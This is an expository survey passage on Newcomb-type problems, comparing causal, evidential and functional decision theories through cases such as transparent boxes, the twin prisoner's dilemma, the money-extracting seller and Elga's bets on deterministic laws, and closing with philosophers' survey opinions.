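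The paper supports the distinction between predictors and lesions with a test that a causalist can run. A follower of CDT is offered a binding commitment to take one box, made before the prediction, and another not to smoke, made before the cancer spreads. She will gladly accept the first and refuse the second. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters to choice, even though they can have the same payoff table.

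FDT faces a difficulty because a function's output is a mathematical fact. If the procedure outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 7337. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction so, as Barnett points out, a chooser could "prove" that any act has as high a payoff as she likes. *Functional Decision Theory* calls the problem technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. The comparison is fair while the chooser is still deliberating and doesn't know the output. But she also needs to know what else to suppose is different when she supposes a different output. The formula takes the graph G as given, and the paper says that how to construct such graphs is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

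Barnett's physical policy node avoids contradictions, since a person's neurons could have been arranged differently. It also gives different advice from FDT in some cases where two agents reason alike. One such case is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who use the same decision procedure and have no contact. Barnett tells two stories about the twins' origin. In the first, a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a machine that runs it. The policy node is the writing, which influences both machines, so Barnett's theory recommends cooperating. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently come up with the same algorithm. The policy node is now one student's design, which doesn't influence the other machine, so the theory recommends defecting. FDT recommends cooperating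 in both stories, because the machines compute the same function either way.

### Which node to set

One kind of diagram can represent all these theories. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives every ordinary variable a second node, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a choice is the chooser's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to the act and another from the rule to the predictor's forecasting method. Further arrows run from that method to the forecast and from the forecast to the payoff.

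Decision theories can differ in whether the chooser evaluates acts or rules, and in whether she conditions on her choice or intervenes on it. She can intervene in a physical graph or in a "logical" one, where changing what a piece of code computes changes the result wherever the code runs. MacDermott and colleagues combine these options to get six theories. In these theories, the chooser takes what she has seen into account when she evaluates acts but not when she evaluates rules.

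| Theory | What the chooser does in the graph | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act (physical) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | Sets the act (logical) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT for rules | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
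| CDT for rules | Sets the rule (physical) | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule (logical) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Barnett's theory applies CDT to rules. Meacham's applies either CDT or EDT to rules, depending on whether the colon in his notation is read causally or evidentially. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's theory and FDT with updating, which they derive from FDT by reversing the arrow from rule to act, so that choosing an act also determines the rule.

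In the twin dilemma, CDT's recommendation depends on where the rule or policy is placed in the causal model, not just on what it is called. MacDermott and colleagues have the twins' shared source code compiled separately for each twin, and they place the rule after compilation. Changing one twin's rule then doesn't change the other's, so CDT for rules defects. Barnett would place the policy at the shared source code, and the same theory would then cooperate.

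When the million is in plain view, a chooser who evaluates rules but takes the full box for granted still gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so considering the rule is not enough to produce one-boxing. The same issue arises for Barnett in counterfactual mugging, where paying is the better policy only if the chooser ignores how the coin landed. The policy graph allows the chooser either to ignore the result or to take it into account. Barnett chooses to ignore it, but finds no compelling argument for this in counterfactual mugging and relies instead on the advantages of the same approach in Parfit's hitchhiker.

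The graphs do clear up one confusion about transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor forecasts whether the chooser will take one box, and her rule is to take one box only if the million is missing. Then any forecast will be wrong. Meacham avoids this by forbidding such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor use her rule to forecast what she would do if she saw a full box. Her rule already determines that, so there is no loop.

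They also compare what a person would have to find out to use each theory. A follower of EDT can watch similar people choose and record what they get. For CDT, an experimenter could assign acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For CDT applied to rules, the experimenter would assign rules instead. A follower of FDT needs to know the effects of a piece of code having a different output everywhere at once, and nobody yet knows, even in principle, what experiment would reveal them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest EDT for rules as an adequate substitute, since it requires only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion, though Barnett and many one-boxers want to smoke in that case.

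AlephNeil's procedure requires someone to mark the prediction nodes before calculating anything. In a mechanised graph, the arrow from the rule to the forecast records the same judgement. The graph makes that judgement explicit and, for the physical theories, testable by experiment, but we still can't derive it from the payoffs.

### When two processes run the same algorithm

FDT's recommendation depends not only on how accurate a forecast is but also on whether the predictor runs the chooser's algorithm or something close enough to it. MacAskill observes that most predictors would not. One might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or how the chooser acted in the past. Another might have painted the transparent box the chooser's favourite colour, knowing that she would struggle to leave it behind. FDT would seem to treat such forecasts as mere correlations and recommend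 taking both boxes. The researcher Abram Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill thinks that accepting it would remove much of their motivation for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

Even when a predictor runs a simulation, it may be unclear whether the simulation runs the chooser's algorithm. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that always shows the opposite sign. If the minus sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. According to MacAskill, no further fact determines which algorithm the foreign machine runs. Whether a simulation runs the chooser's algorithm would likewise depend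 on how one reads its output, and so would FDT's advice.

A loose standard for when two processes run the same algorithm doesn't help him accept the theory. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs any algorithm that someone can map onto its states, so a single process runs many. If something in the US economy happened to match the chooser's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different as well as the forecast, and she would have to take that into account when choosing between the boxes.

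His objection about sudden jumps starts from a physical condition that inclines people towards taking one box and separately causes money to be in the closed box. FDT recommends taking both boxes here, as it does in the lesion case. Suppose instead that an onlooker examines the condition and fills the box for people who have it. The onlooker is making a prediction, so FDT would presumably recommend taking one box. Onlookers who only half understand what they are doing, or don't understand it at all, fall between these two cases, so at some point a tiny difference must change FDT's recommendation.

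A switch in advice is not a fault in itself. EDT changes its answer when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but the two options are worth almost the same at that point. FDT's switch is stranger because, with the accuracy fixed at 99%, the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 as soon as the onlooker counts as running the algorithm.

### Armstrong's search for a mapping

Armstrong's modified FDT declines to define when two algorithms are the same. It asks only whether the chooser can point to a mapping between them, in the sense of a relabelling of inputs and outputs. She decides as follows:

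1. She works out what CDT recommends and what it is worth to her. This is the default.
2. She searches for likely mappings between her own decision process and other processes in the world.
3. For each mapping, she finds the plan with the highest expected payoff, assuming that her choice also fixes what the matched process does. She weights this by the probability that the mapping is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her choice, as CDT says.
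4. If the best of these plans beats the default, she follows it. If not, she follows CDT.

The evidence that another process maps onto an agent's own can be ordinary. A faithful simulation hardly needs checking. Two sorting programs may work differently inside and still always give the same result, and two negotiators from one culture may match only in how they respond to a low offer. When the agent can't see inside a process, she can look for inputs that make its output differ from hers. She can also test a supposed predictor with randomised trials to rule out that it relies on a gene.

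Suppose she gives probability s to the predictor having simulated her faithfully. If it hasn't, the box is full with some fixed probability, whatever she does. Compared with following CDT, taking one box gains $1,000,000 if the mapping is real and costs the sure $1,000 either way, so its advantage is

s × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

She should take one box when s is above 0.001. A causalist who thinks she might be the simulation and reasons as a thirder reaches the same threshold.

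This settles the case of the calculators, because the relabelling that connects them is easy to state and either reading of the minus sign is acceptable. It also settles the case of the US economy. Some contrived mapping may connect a person's reasoning to the economy, but nobody has proposed one that she could confirm and benefit from, so she doesn't include it in her calculation.

The jump also becomes less troubling. Armstrong accepts that the advice changes more than once across the range of predictors. The chooser takes both boxes against a predictor that looks only at nationality, and a Scot who does so gets the best outcome, a full box and the extra $1,000. She usually takes both against a shrewd human judge as well, because the judge's gut feeling is too loosely connected to her reasoning. She takes one box against a simulator, but if she becomes clever enough to tell whether she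 is inside the simulation, her best plan is to take one box there and both in reality. In the formula above, the advantage of taking one box rises steadily with s and is zero where the advice changes, as it is at EDT's threshold.

That works when the chooser is unsure how the predictor operates. MacAskill's half-comprehending onlooker poses a different problem, because the chooser could know exactly how the onlooker works and still not know whether it counts as a match. Armstrong allows partial mappings, which suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with a measure of how often the forecast would change if her reasoning did. That measure depends on what counts as a change in her reasoning. A forecast based on nationality would stay the same if an experimenter changed her reasoning by giving her a new argument, but it might change if the experimenter did so by having her grow up in another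 country. Armstrong's examples favour the narrower kind of change, like the new argument, and his procedure relies on the chooser's good sense to recognise it.

The default also needs a more exact definition. The threshold of 0.001 assumes that, when the chooser calculates the value of following CDT, she expects a real simulation to follow CDT too. If she instead uses her present confidence that the box is full, the procedure can defeat itself. Someone who knows that people like her take one box may be certain that a perfect simulator has filled it. She would then value the default, taking both boxes, at $1,001,000, which is more than one-boxing can yield. She would therefore return to CDT, and the simulator would have foreseen this and left the box empty.

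Even if that is repaired, a causalist can reject the third step. Armstrong offers a practical way to recognise that two processes match, then assumes that the chooser settles the other process's output by choosing her own. A two-boxer can accept that the simulation matched her reasoning in every detail but point out that it finished running before she reached the boxes.

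## Which decision theory should govern Newcomb-type problems

A one-boxer can ask a two-boxer, "If your way of choosing is rational, why aren't you rich?" Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is 99% accurate about each group. The one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about whether they show that one-boxing is rational.

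Causalists reply that the two groups had different opportunities. It helps to sort the same 2,000 people by what was in their closed box:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box full | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Closed box empty | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |

In each row, the people who took both boxes did $1,000 better than those who took one. But most one-boxers faced a full box, while most two-boxers faced an empty one. Two-boxers therefore argue that the averages mislead, as in the hospital records where a useless drug seemed harmful because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. One-boxers answer that a doctor's reasoning doesn't make her patients severely ill, whereas the two-boxers' reasoning is why the predictor left their boxes empty.

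Some causalists add that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, calls this false, because the predictor pays for a forecast of one-boxing, whatever the reasons for the choice. If one-boxing is irrational, causalists should accept that rational people sometimes end up poorer. But Greene doesn't think the one-boxers' wealth vindicates EDT either. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT take both and end up as poor as followers of CDT.

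### Judging theories by experiment

Greene proposes to study decision theories as a pharmacologist studies drugs, by working out what they do, but through imaginary experiments. The experimenter describes what the chooser believes, imagines a world whose chances match those beliefs, and works out the average effect of changing one thing while controlling for the rest.

In Greene's view, the two camps disagree about what the experimenter should vary. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act can't influence, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory people use, starting before the prediction, theories that recommend taking one box do far better. Both experiments measure causal effects, so a person can reason causally and still take one box. The second experiment also favours one-boxing when the million is visible.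 In the smoking lesion problem it favours smoking, because neither the act nor the theory behind it influences who has the lesion.

Greene sets conditions on a fair test. The choosers must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and the rewards must not depend directly on which theory someone follows. A demon killing everyone who follows CDT would not be evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who received a flu treatment would not be evidence against the treatment. Newcomb's problem meets these conditions, since the reward depends on a predicted choice. A case where the prediction was made before the chooser's birth falls outside the test, because no theory she adopts can influence the prediction, and an experiment would instead measure the effect of whatever produced her.

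None of the older theories fully satisfies Greene. McClennen's resolute chooser takes both boxes if she first hears of the predictor when she reaches the boxes. Meacham's chooser, who plans without any evidence, doesn't know whether the prediction has happened yet. On a causal reading, she plans to take one box only if she assigns a high enough probability to the prediction still being in the future. With a near-perfect predictor, a probability of about 0.001 is enough, but it is hard to say what probability someone with no evidence should assign.

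A causalist can accept the results of both experiments and ask why the second should determine what is rational. Greene answers that it would be odd for rationality to put people at a disadvantage once we have removed all differences in their abilities, beliefs and luck. But the two sides disagree about what counts as luck. A two-boxer considers an empty box bad luck, while Greene considers it an effect of the theory the two-boxer follows.

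### Paying for a bet that loses on average

The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never loses money, because she expects an empty box and so would pay at most $1,000 to play. But in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed a case in which a follower of causal decision theory pays for something he could have refused at no cost.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and he has no way of randomizing that she can't foresee. Whichever box he buys therefore contains the $3 with a probability of only 0.25, and buying it is worth

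0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT tells him to walk away. CDT tells him to use his present probabilities, which his purchase can't affect. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. Buying that box has a causal value of at least

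0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

So he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

In a second version, the buyer loses money for certain instead of on average. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects, as any onlooker would, to lose $0.25 on it. If he follows CDT, he therefore pays the $0.20, although he could keep all his money by refusing both offers. He pays because of what he will do on Tuesday, so he would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT the next day.

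The appeal to different opportunities is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, because everyone who meets the seller can walk away without losing anything. A causalist can still say that the buyer had a better option than walking away, since if the seller predicted a purchase, the other box held $3 and buying it would have gained $2. But the buyer didn't know which box that was, and he knew that people who pick as he does usually pick wrong.

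Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish several responses open to a causalist. The first is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough, but the seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right 60% of the time, she can lower the prize to $2.25. Buying a box then loses $0.10 on average (0.4 × $2.25 − $1), while CDT assigns the better-looking box an expected gain of at least $0.125. People are at least that predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Anyone with the source code of a deterministic computer program could predict it completely.

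If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't foresee, he can buy a box at random and earn $0.50 on average. But CDT never requires him to toss it. It recommends tossing only when the boxes look equally good, and then it also allows him to pick either one. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing would then cause a loss of about $1, so the buyer chooses a box without tossing, as before.

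More careful deliberation doesn't help the buyer either. As he leans towards the first box, he suspects that it is empty and begins to prefer the second. When he is evenly divided between them, each still looks worth at least $0.50. If he becomes sure that he will walk away, he expects the seller to have foreseen this and filled both boxes, so buying looks even better. A causalist who wants him to keep his dollar has to change CDT or add something to it. One who accepts the loss is in the same position as Schwarz, who called the $60 exchange "still worrying".

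### Two bets on deterministic laws

In both of these cases, somebody profits from predicting the chooser. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, builds on work by Ahmed to raise a problem for CDT that involves no such opponent. In that problem, two answers that a causalist wants to give are incompatible.

Let D be the hypothesis that a certain deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature. If D is true, the complete state of the world at one moment determines what happens at every other moment. You think D is more likely than not. In the first problem, you bet on D by raising your hand or against it by keeping your hand down, and all you want is to be right. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

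In the second problem, H is the hypothesis that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that you now raise your hand. You receive $1,000,000 if H is true, and another $1,000 if you keep your hand down. Nothing you do now influences the world in 1900, so keeping your hand down pays $1,000 more whether or not H is true, and a causalist will keep their hand down. The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the distant past in place of the closed box.

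EDT and the standard versions of CDT all value an act by supposing that you perform it and then averaging over what might be the case. They differ only in how they do the supposing. Write Pr_up and Pr_down for your probabilities when you suppose each act. The answer to the second problem requires that H be no more probable when you suppose raising your hand than when you suppose keeping it down, if it is to hold however small the sure prize is. But then

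Pr_up(D) ≤ Pr_up(H) ≤ Pr_down(H) ≤ Pr_down(not D).

The first step holds because if D is true and your hand is up, H must also be true. The last step holds because if H is true and your hand is down, D must be false. So betting on D is no more likely to win than betting against it, and the theory can't recommend raising your hand in the first problem.

Elga surveys the possible responses. One could say that your choice does influence which laws hold, that the past would have been different if you had acted differently, or that such cases aren't genuine decisions. One could also look for a theory that doesn't evaluate acts by supposing that they are performed, but this would mean abandoning every well-known form of CDT.

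In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT by denying that you would face the two bets with the same probabilities. You may start with the same opinions, but the prizes affect what you expect yourself to do, and therefore what you think a predictor foresaw. A set of laws that implies your behaviour counts as a predictor here.

In one of Fusco's illustrations, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there tonight or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would go. You start out 75% confident that she foresaw you staying, so CDT values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. You lean towards staying, which makes you surer that the $10 is there, and you end up certain to stay. In a companion case, the predictor paid $20 into your bank account if she foresaw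 you staying, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus whatever she foresaw. Going always leaves you $5 better off, so you go, even though you become surer along the way that she didn't pay in the $20.

The same starting opinions have led to two different choices and two sets of final opinions. Fusco thinks the same happens with the bets on the laws. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both answers, but a causalist who deliberates wouldn't use a single set. If you faced both bets at once, their prizes would add up, and unless the sure prize were worth more than the bet on D, neither act would dominate the other, so CDT's commitment to dominance wouldn't settle what you should do.

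This defence leaves some of the difficulty, because you still have to suppose the act that you don't expect to perform. By the end of the second problem you expect to keep your hand down. If you suppose raising it and hold the laws fixed, the past must have been different, and you would have the million. You must instead hold the past fixed and let the laws change to get the causalist's answer. In the first problem you expect to raise your hand, and you must hold the laws fixed. If you held the past fixed, keeping your hand down would mean that D was false, and betting against it would win. A causalist therefore needs a reason to treat the two problems differently, or must let you suppose combinations of laws, past and act that the laws exclude.

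### Making the two rules agree

One attempt to reconcile EDT and CDT argues that EDT, properly followed, leads to taking both boxes, while another argues that CDT, properly understood, may lead to taking only one.

The first develops Eells's idea that a chooser who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the closed box from her act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) favors taking one box only while the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. With a 99% predictor, this gap starts at 0.98. It shrinks as the chooser reflects on her beliefs and desires and learns much of what the predictor knew about her.

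Skyrms found that this process can stall. He assumed that the gap closes only as she becomes certain of what she will do. As she leans towards one box, the gap narrows, and at 0.001 the two options tie. She then has no reason to lean further, so she remains almost certain to take one box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sees no reason for her to stop deliberating at a tie. If she keeps learning about her own inclinations, the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes becomes the better option, and she ends up certain to take both.

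Huttegger's result requires that the agent act with "integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. It can fail if she thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't find out by reflection. David Lewis objected to Eells that decision theory should also advise people who don't know their own minds. Huttegger replies that we should compare EDT and CDT at their best, and that whether people can follow them is a separate question.

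That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it doesn't resolve the problem as Neal specifies it, where the gap stays at 0.98 whatever the chooser learns about her own inclinations. Huttegger's argument bears on whether a chooser with integrity could ever face that problem. The reconciliation doesn't make her rich either, since an accurate predictor will foresee her final choice and leave the box empty.

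It also doesn't extend easily to other cases. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applied the method to a traveller who learns that Death will come for her tomorrow, in whichever city he has predicted she will be. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo lowers her payoff by 1. EDT recommends staying, because Death will probably find her anyway and staying avoids that loss. CDT gives no stable advice, because whichever option she expects to take, the other looks better. If Death is never wrong, CDT rates the two options equally when she is 45% confident that she will flee.

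Khan shows that in Newcomb's problem the chooser ends up taking both boxes no matter how the link between act and forecast fades. In the Damascus problem, the outcome depends on how the link fades, and under one plausible assumption the method gives no definite answer. EDT and CDT then agree only under further assumptions that Khan finds questionable.

Greene's approach does give an answer in Ahmed's version of this story, in which the traveller may pay $1 to choose her city with a coin that Death can't predict. Half of those who pay survive, and almost nobody else does, so a successful theory will recommend paying. It is less clear that an evaluation of single acts can support this, because travelling to either city seems to have the same effects with or without the coin, apart from the lost dollar.

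In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) ask what makes something a cause. Their example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who in 1954 imagined finding that an envelope never contained a bill if he said "Click!" before opening it. The pattern holds for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying "Click!". Price and Liu turn the story into a Newcomb problem by charging him tuppence each time, so that he saves tuppence by keeping quiet, whatever the envelope contains.

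They then present the causalist with a dilemma. If she identifies causes by a test unrelated to rational action, such as that a cause can't come later than its effect, she must explain why rational people should always respect that test, even when a reliable pattern like Dummett's violates it. If instead A counts as a cause of B because it makes sense to do A in order to get B, nobody can say whether taking one box causes the million to be there until they have settled whether taking one box makes sense. CDT can't help them settle that. On this second view, which Price and Liu favour, either CDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem or EDT takes precedence, depending on how one uses the word "cause".

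A causalist can reply that if Dummett had kept quiet, he would still have received no bill and would have had his tuppence. Dummett distrusted such conditionals in cases that run against the ordinary order of causes. But his story also differs from Newcomb's problem, where the chooser's predisposition explains the pattern in the ordinary way. Someone can therefore pay for the "Click!" and still take both boxes. The causalist can answer the first half of the dilemma by appealing to experiments. If an unforeseeable coin toss determined whether people said "Click!" or kept quiet, and those who said it still got no bills, she would have evidence that the word made a difference and a reason to care about it.

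### Acts or designs

Much of the disagreement about success is over whether decision theory should evaluate acts or the agents that perform them. Schwarz discussed this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where he published his referee report on a paper defending FDT. He had recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper.

Schwarz argues that whether FDT does better than CDT depends on how one measures success. Suppose a follower of each theory faces the same transparent boxes. If the million is there, the follower of CDT leaves with $1,001,000 and the follower of FDT with $1,000,000. If it isn't, the follower of CDT leaves with $1,000 and the follower of FDT with nothing. CDT does better in both cases. FDT does better if we also count how often each kind of agent finds the million, which is what matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over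 its lifetime.

Even an engineer might hesitate over another of Schwarz's cases. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, and by following it he has a worse life than a follower of CDT would.

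One reader objected that if the father's choice always matches the son's, the story implies an endless line of ancestors and makes no sense. If the match is only likely, the reader argued, FDT still does better, because it makes the son more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he had meant the version in which the match is only likely. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to test theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He added that he couldn't prove his test was better.

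The June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* goes further. It argues that decision theories are about which act is rational at the time of choosing, and that which dispositions are useful and how to program an AI are different questions. In its example, a predictor puts everybody to sleep and wakes you only if it foresees that you will painfully cut off your own leg thirty years later. Under FDT, you should cut it off when the day comes, even though you have already been awake for thirty years. The case is like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that what you must do comes later and is much worse, so it shows vividly what it means to keep to a policy that can no longer do you any good.

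The 2026 essay also rejects the claim that FDT earns the most. If a predictor paid people for being two-boxers, as in Newcomb's Revenge, two-boxers would be richer. In the smoking lesion problem, followers of EDT abstain and, according to the essay, have better health on average as a result. Each theory does best by its own standard, which is what the act causes for CDT, what it indicates for EDT, and what follows from an algorithm's output for FDT. The essay also objects that FDT does not specify how other algorithms would change along with one's own.

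Readers on LessWrong disputed most of this. One complained that the essay's conclusion is true by definition if decision theory is only about single acts. Others repeated that for any theory, someone can invent a world where its followers do badly, so such worlds are not evidence against a theory. The predictor who pays two-boxers is a subtler case because it responds to a choice, but a follower of FDT who knew about it would count its prize when deciding whether to take one box or both. The claim about health is weaker. If a whole population adopted EDT and stopped smoking, just as many people would have the lesion as before, and the population would have lost the pleasure of smoking.

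Another reader argued that CDT has a similar gap in its foundations, because it too must say what would have been different if the chooser had acted differently. This argument has some merit, and Elga's two bets are an example of the problem. But experiments can often measure the effects of an act, while nobody yet knows how to measure the counterfactuals FDT needs.

The two sides may agree on how to design a machine even when they disagree on how to act. Suppose a follower of CDT is building a machine that will later face Newcomb's problem. As with binding oneself, CDT's recommendation depends on timing. It recommends a machine that takes one box if the predictor will examine the finished machine, and one that takes both if the prediction was made before the work began. A follower of CDT may therefore build a successor that follows neither CDT nor FDT. Supporters of FDT take this as a sign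 that CDT is defective, since it advises its followers to replace it, while causalists see building the successor only as an act with good effects.

Schwarz would leave the decision rule alone and change what the agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins get five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin who cares about the other's sentence as much as her own counts the total, which is two years if neither confesses and ten otherwise. A causalist who cares about others therefore stays silent, since her silence can reduce the total but never increase it. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepts because such situations hardly ever arise.

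A developer can also influence an AI model's views on decision theory unintentionally. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) found that training that rewarded the language model Kimi K2.6 for outscoring other runs of itself made it 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. This finding is not evidence about which theory is rational.

### How opinion divides

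Philosophers as a whole are split, while specialists mostly take both boxes. In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 31.19% of respondents accepted or leaned towards one box, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* leaves out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough:

| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
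|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers surveyed | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists among them | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Other groups favor one-boxing. After *Scientific American* discussed the problem in 1974, about 74% of the readers who sent in their opinions (483 of 652) would have taken one box. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users with more than 1,000 responses, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. The magazine's readers chose whether to write in, and many LessWrong users had read Yudkowsky's arguments for one-boxing, so neither group is a representative sample of the general public.

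The 2026 essay treats the near-unanimous rejection of FDT by academic decision theorists as a reason to doubt it. The survey is weaker evidence against FDT than this suggests, because respondents chose between boxes, not theories, and someone who follows EDT can also take one box. The survey also doesn't show why specialists differ from their colleagues. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them to take both boxes, or people who already found causal reasoning natural may have been more likely to enter the field.
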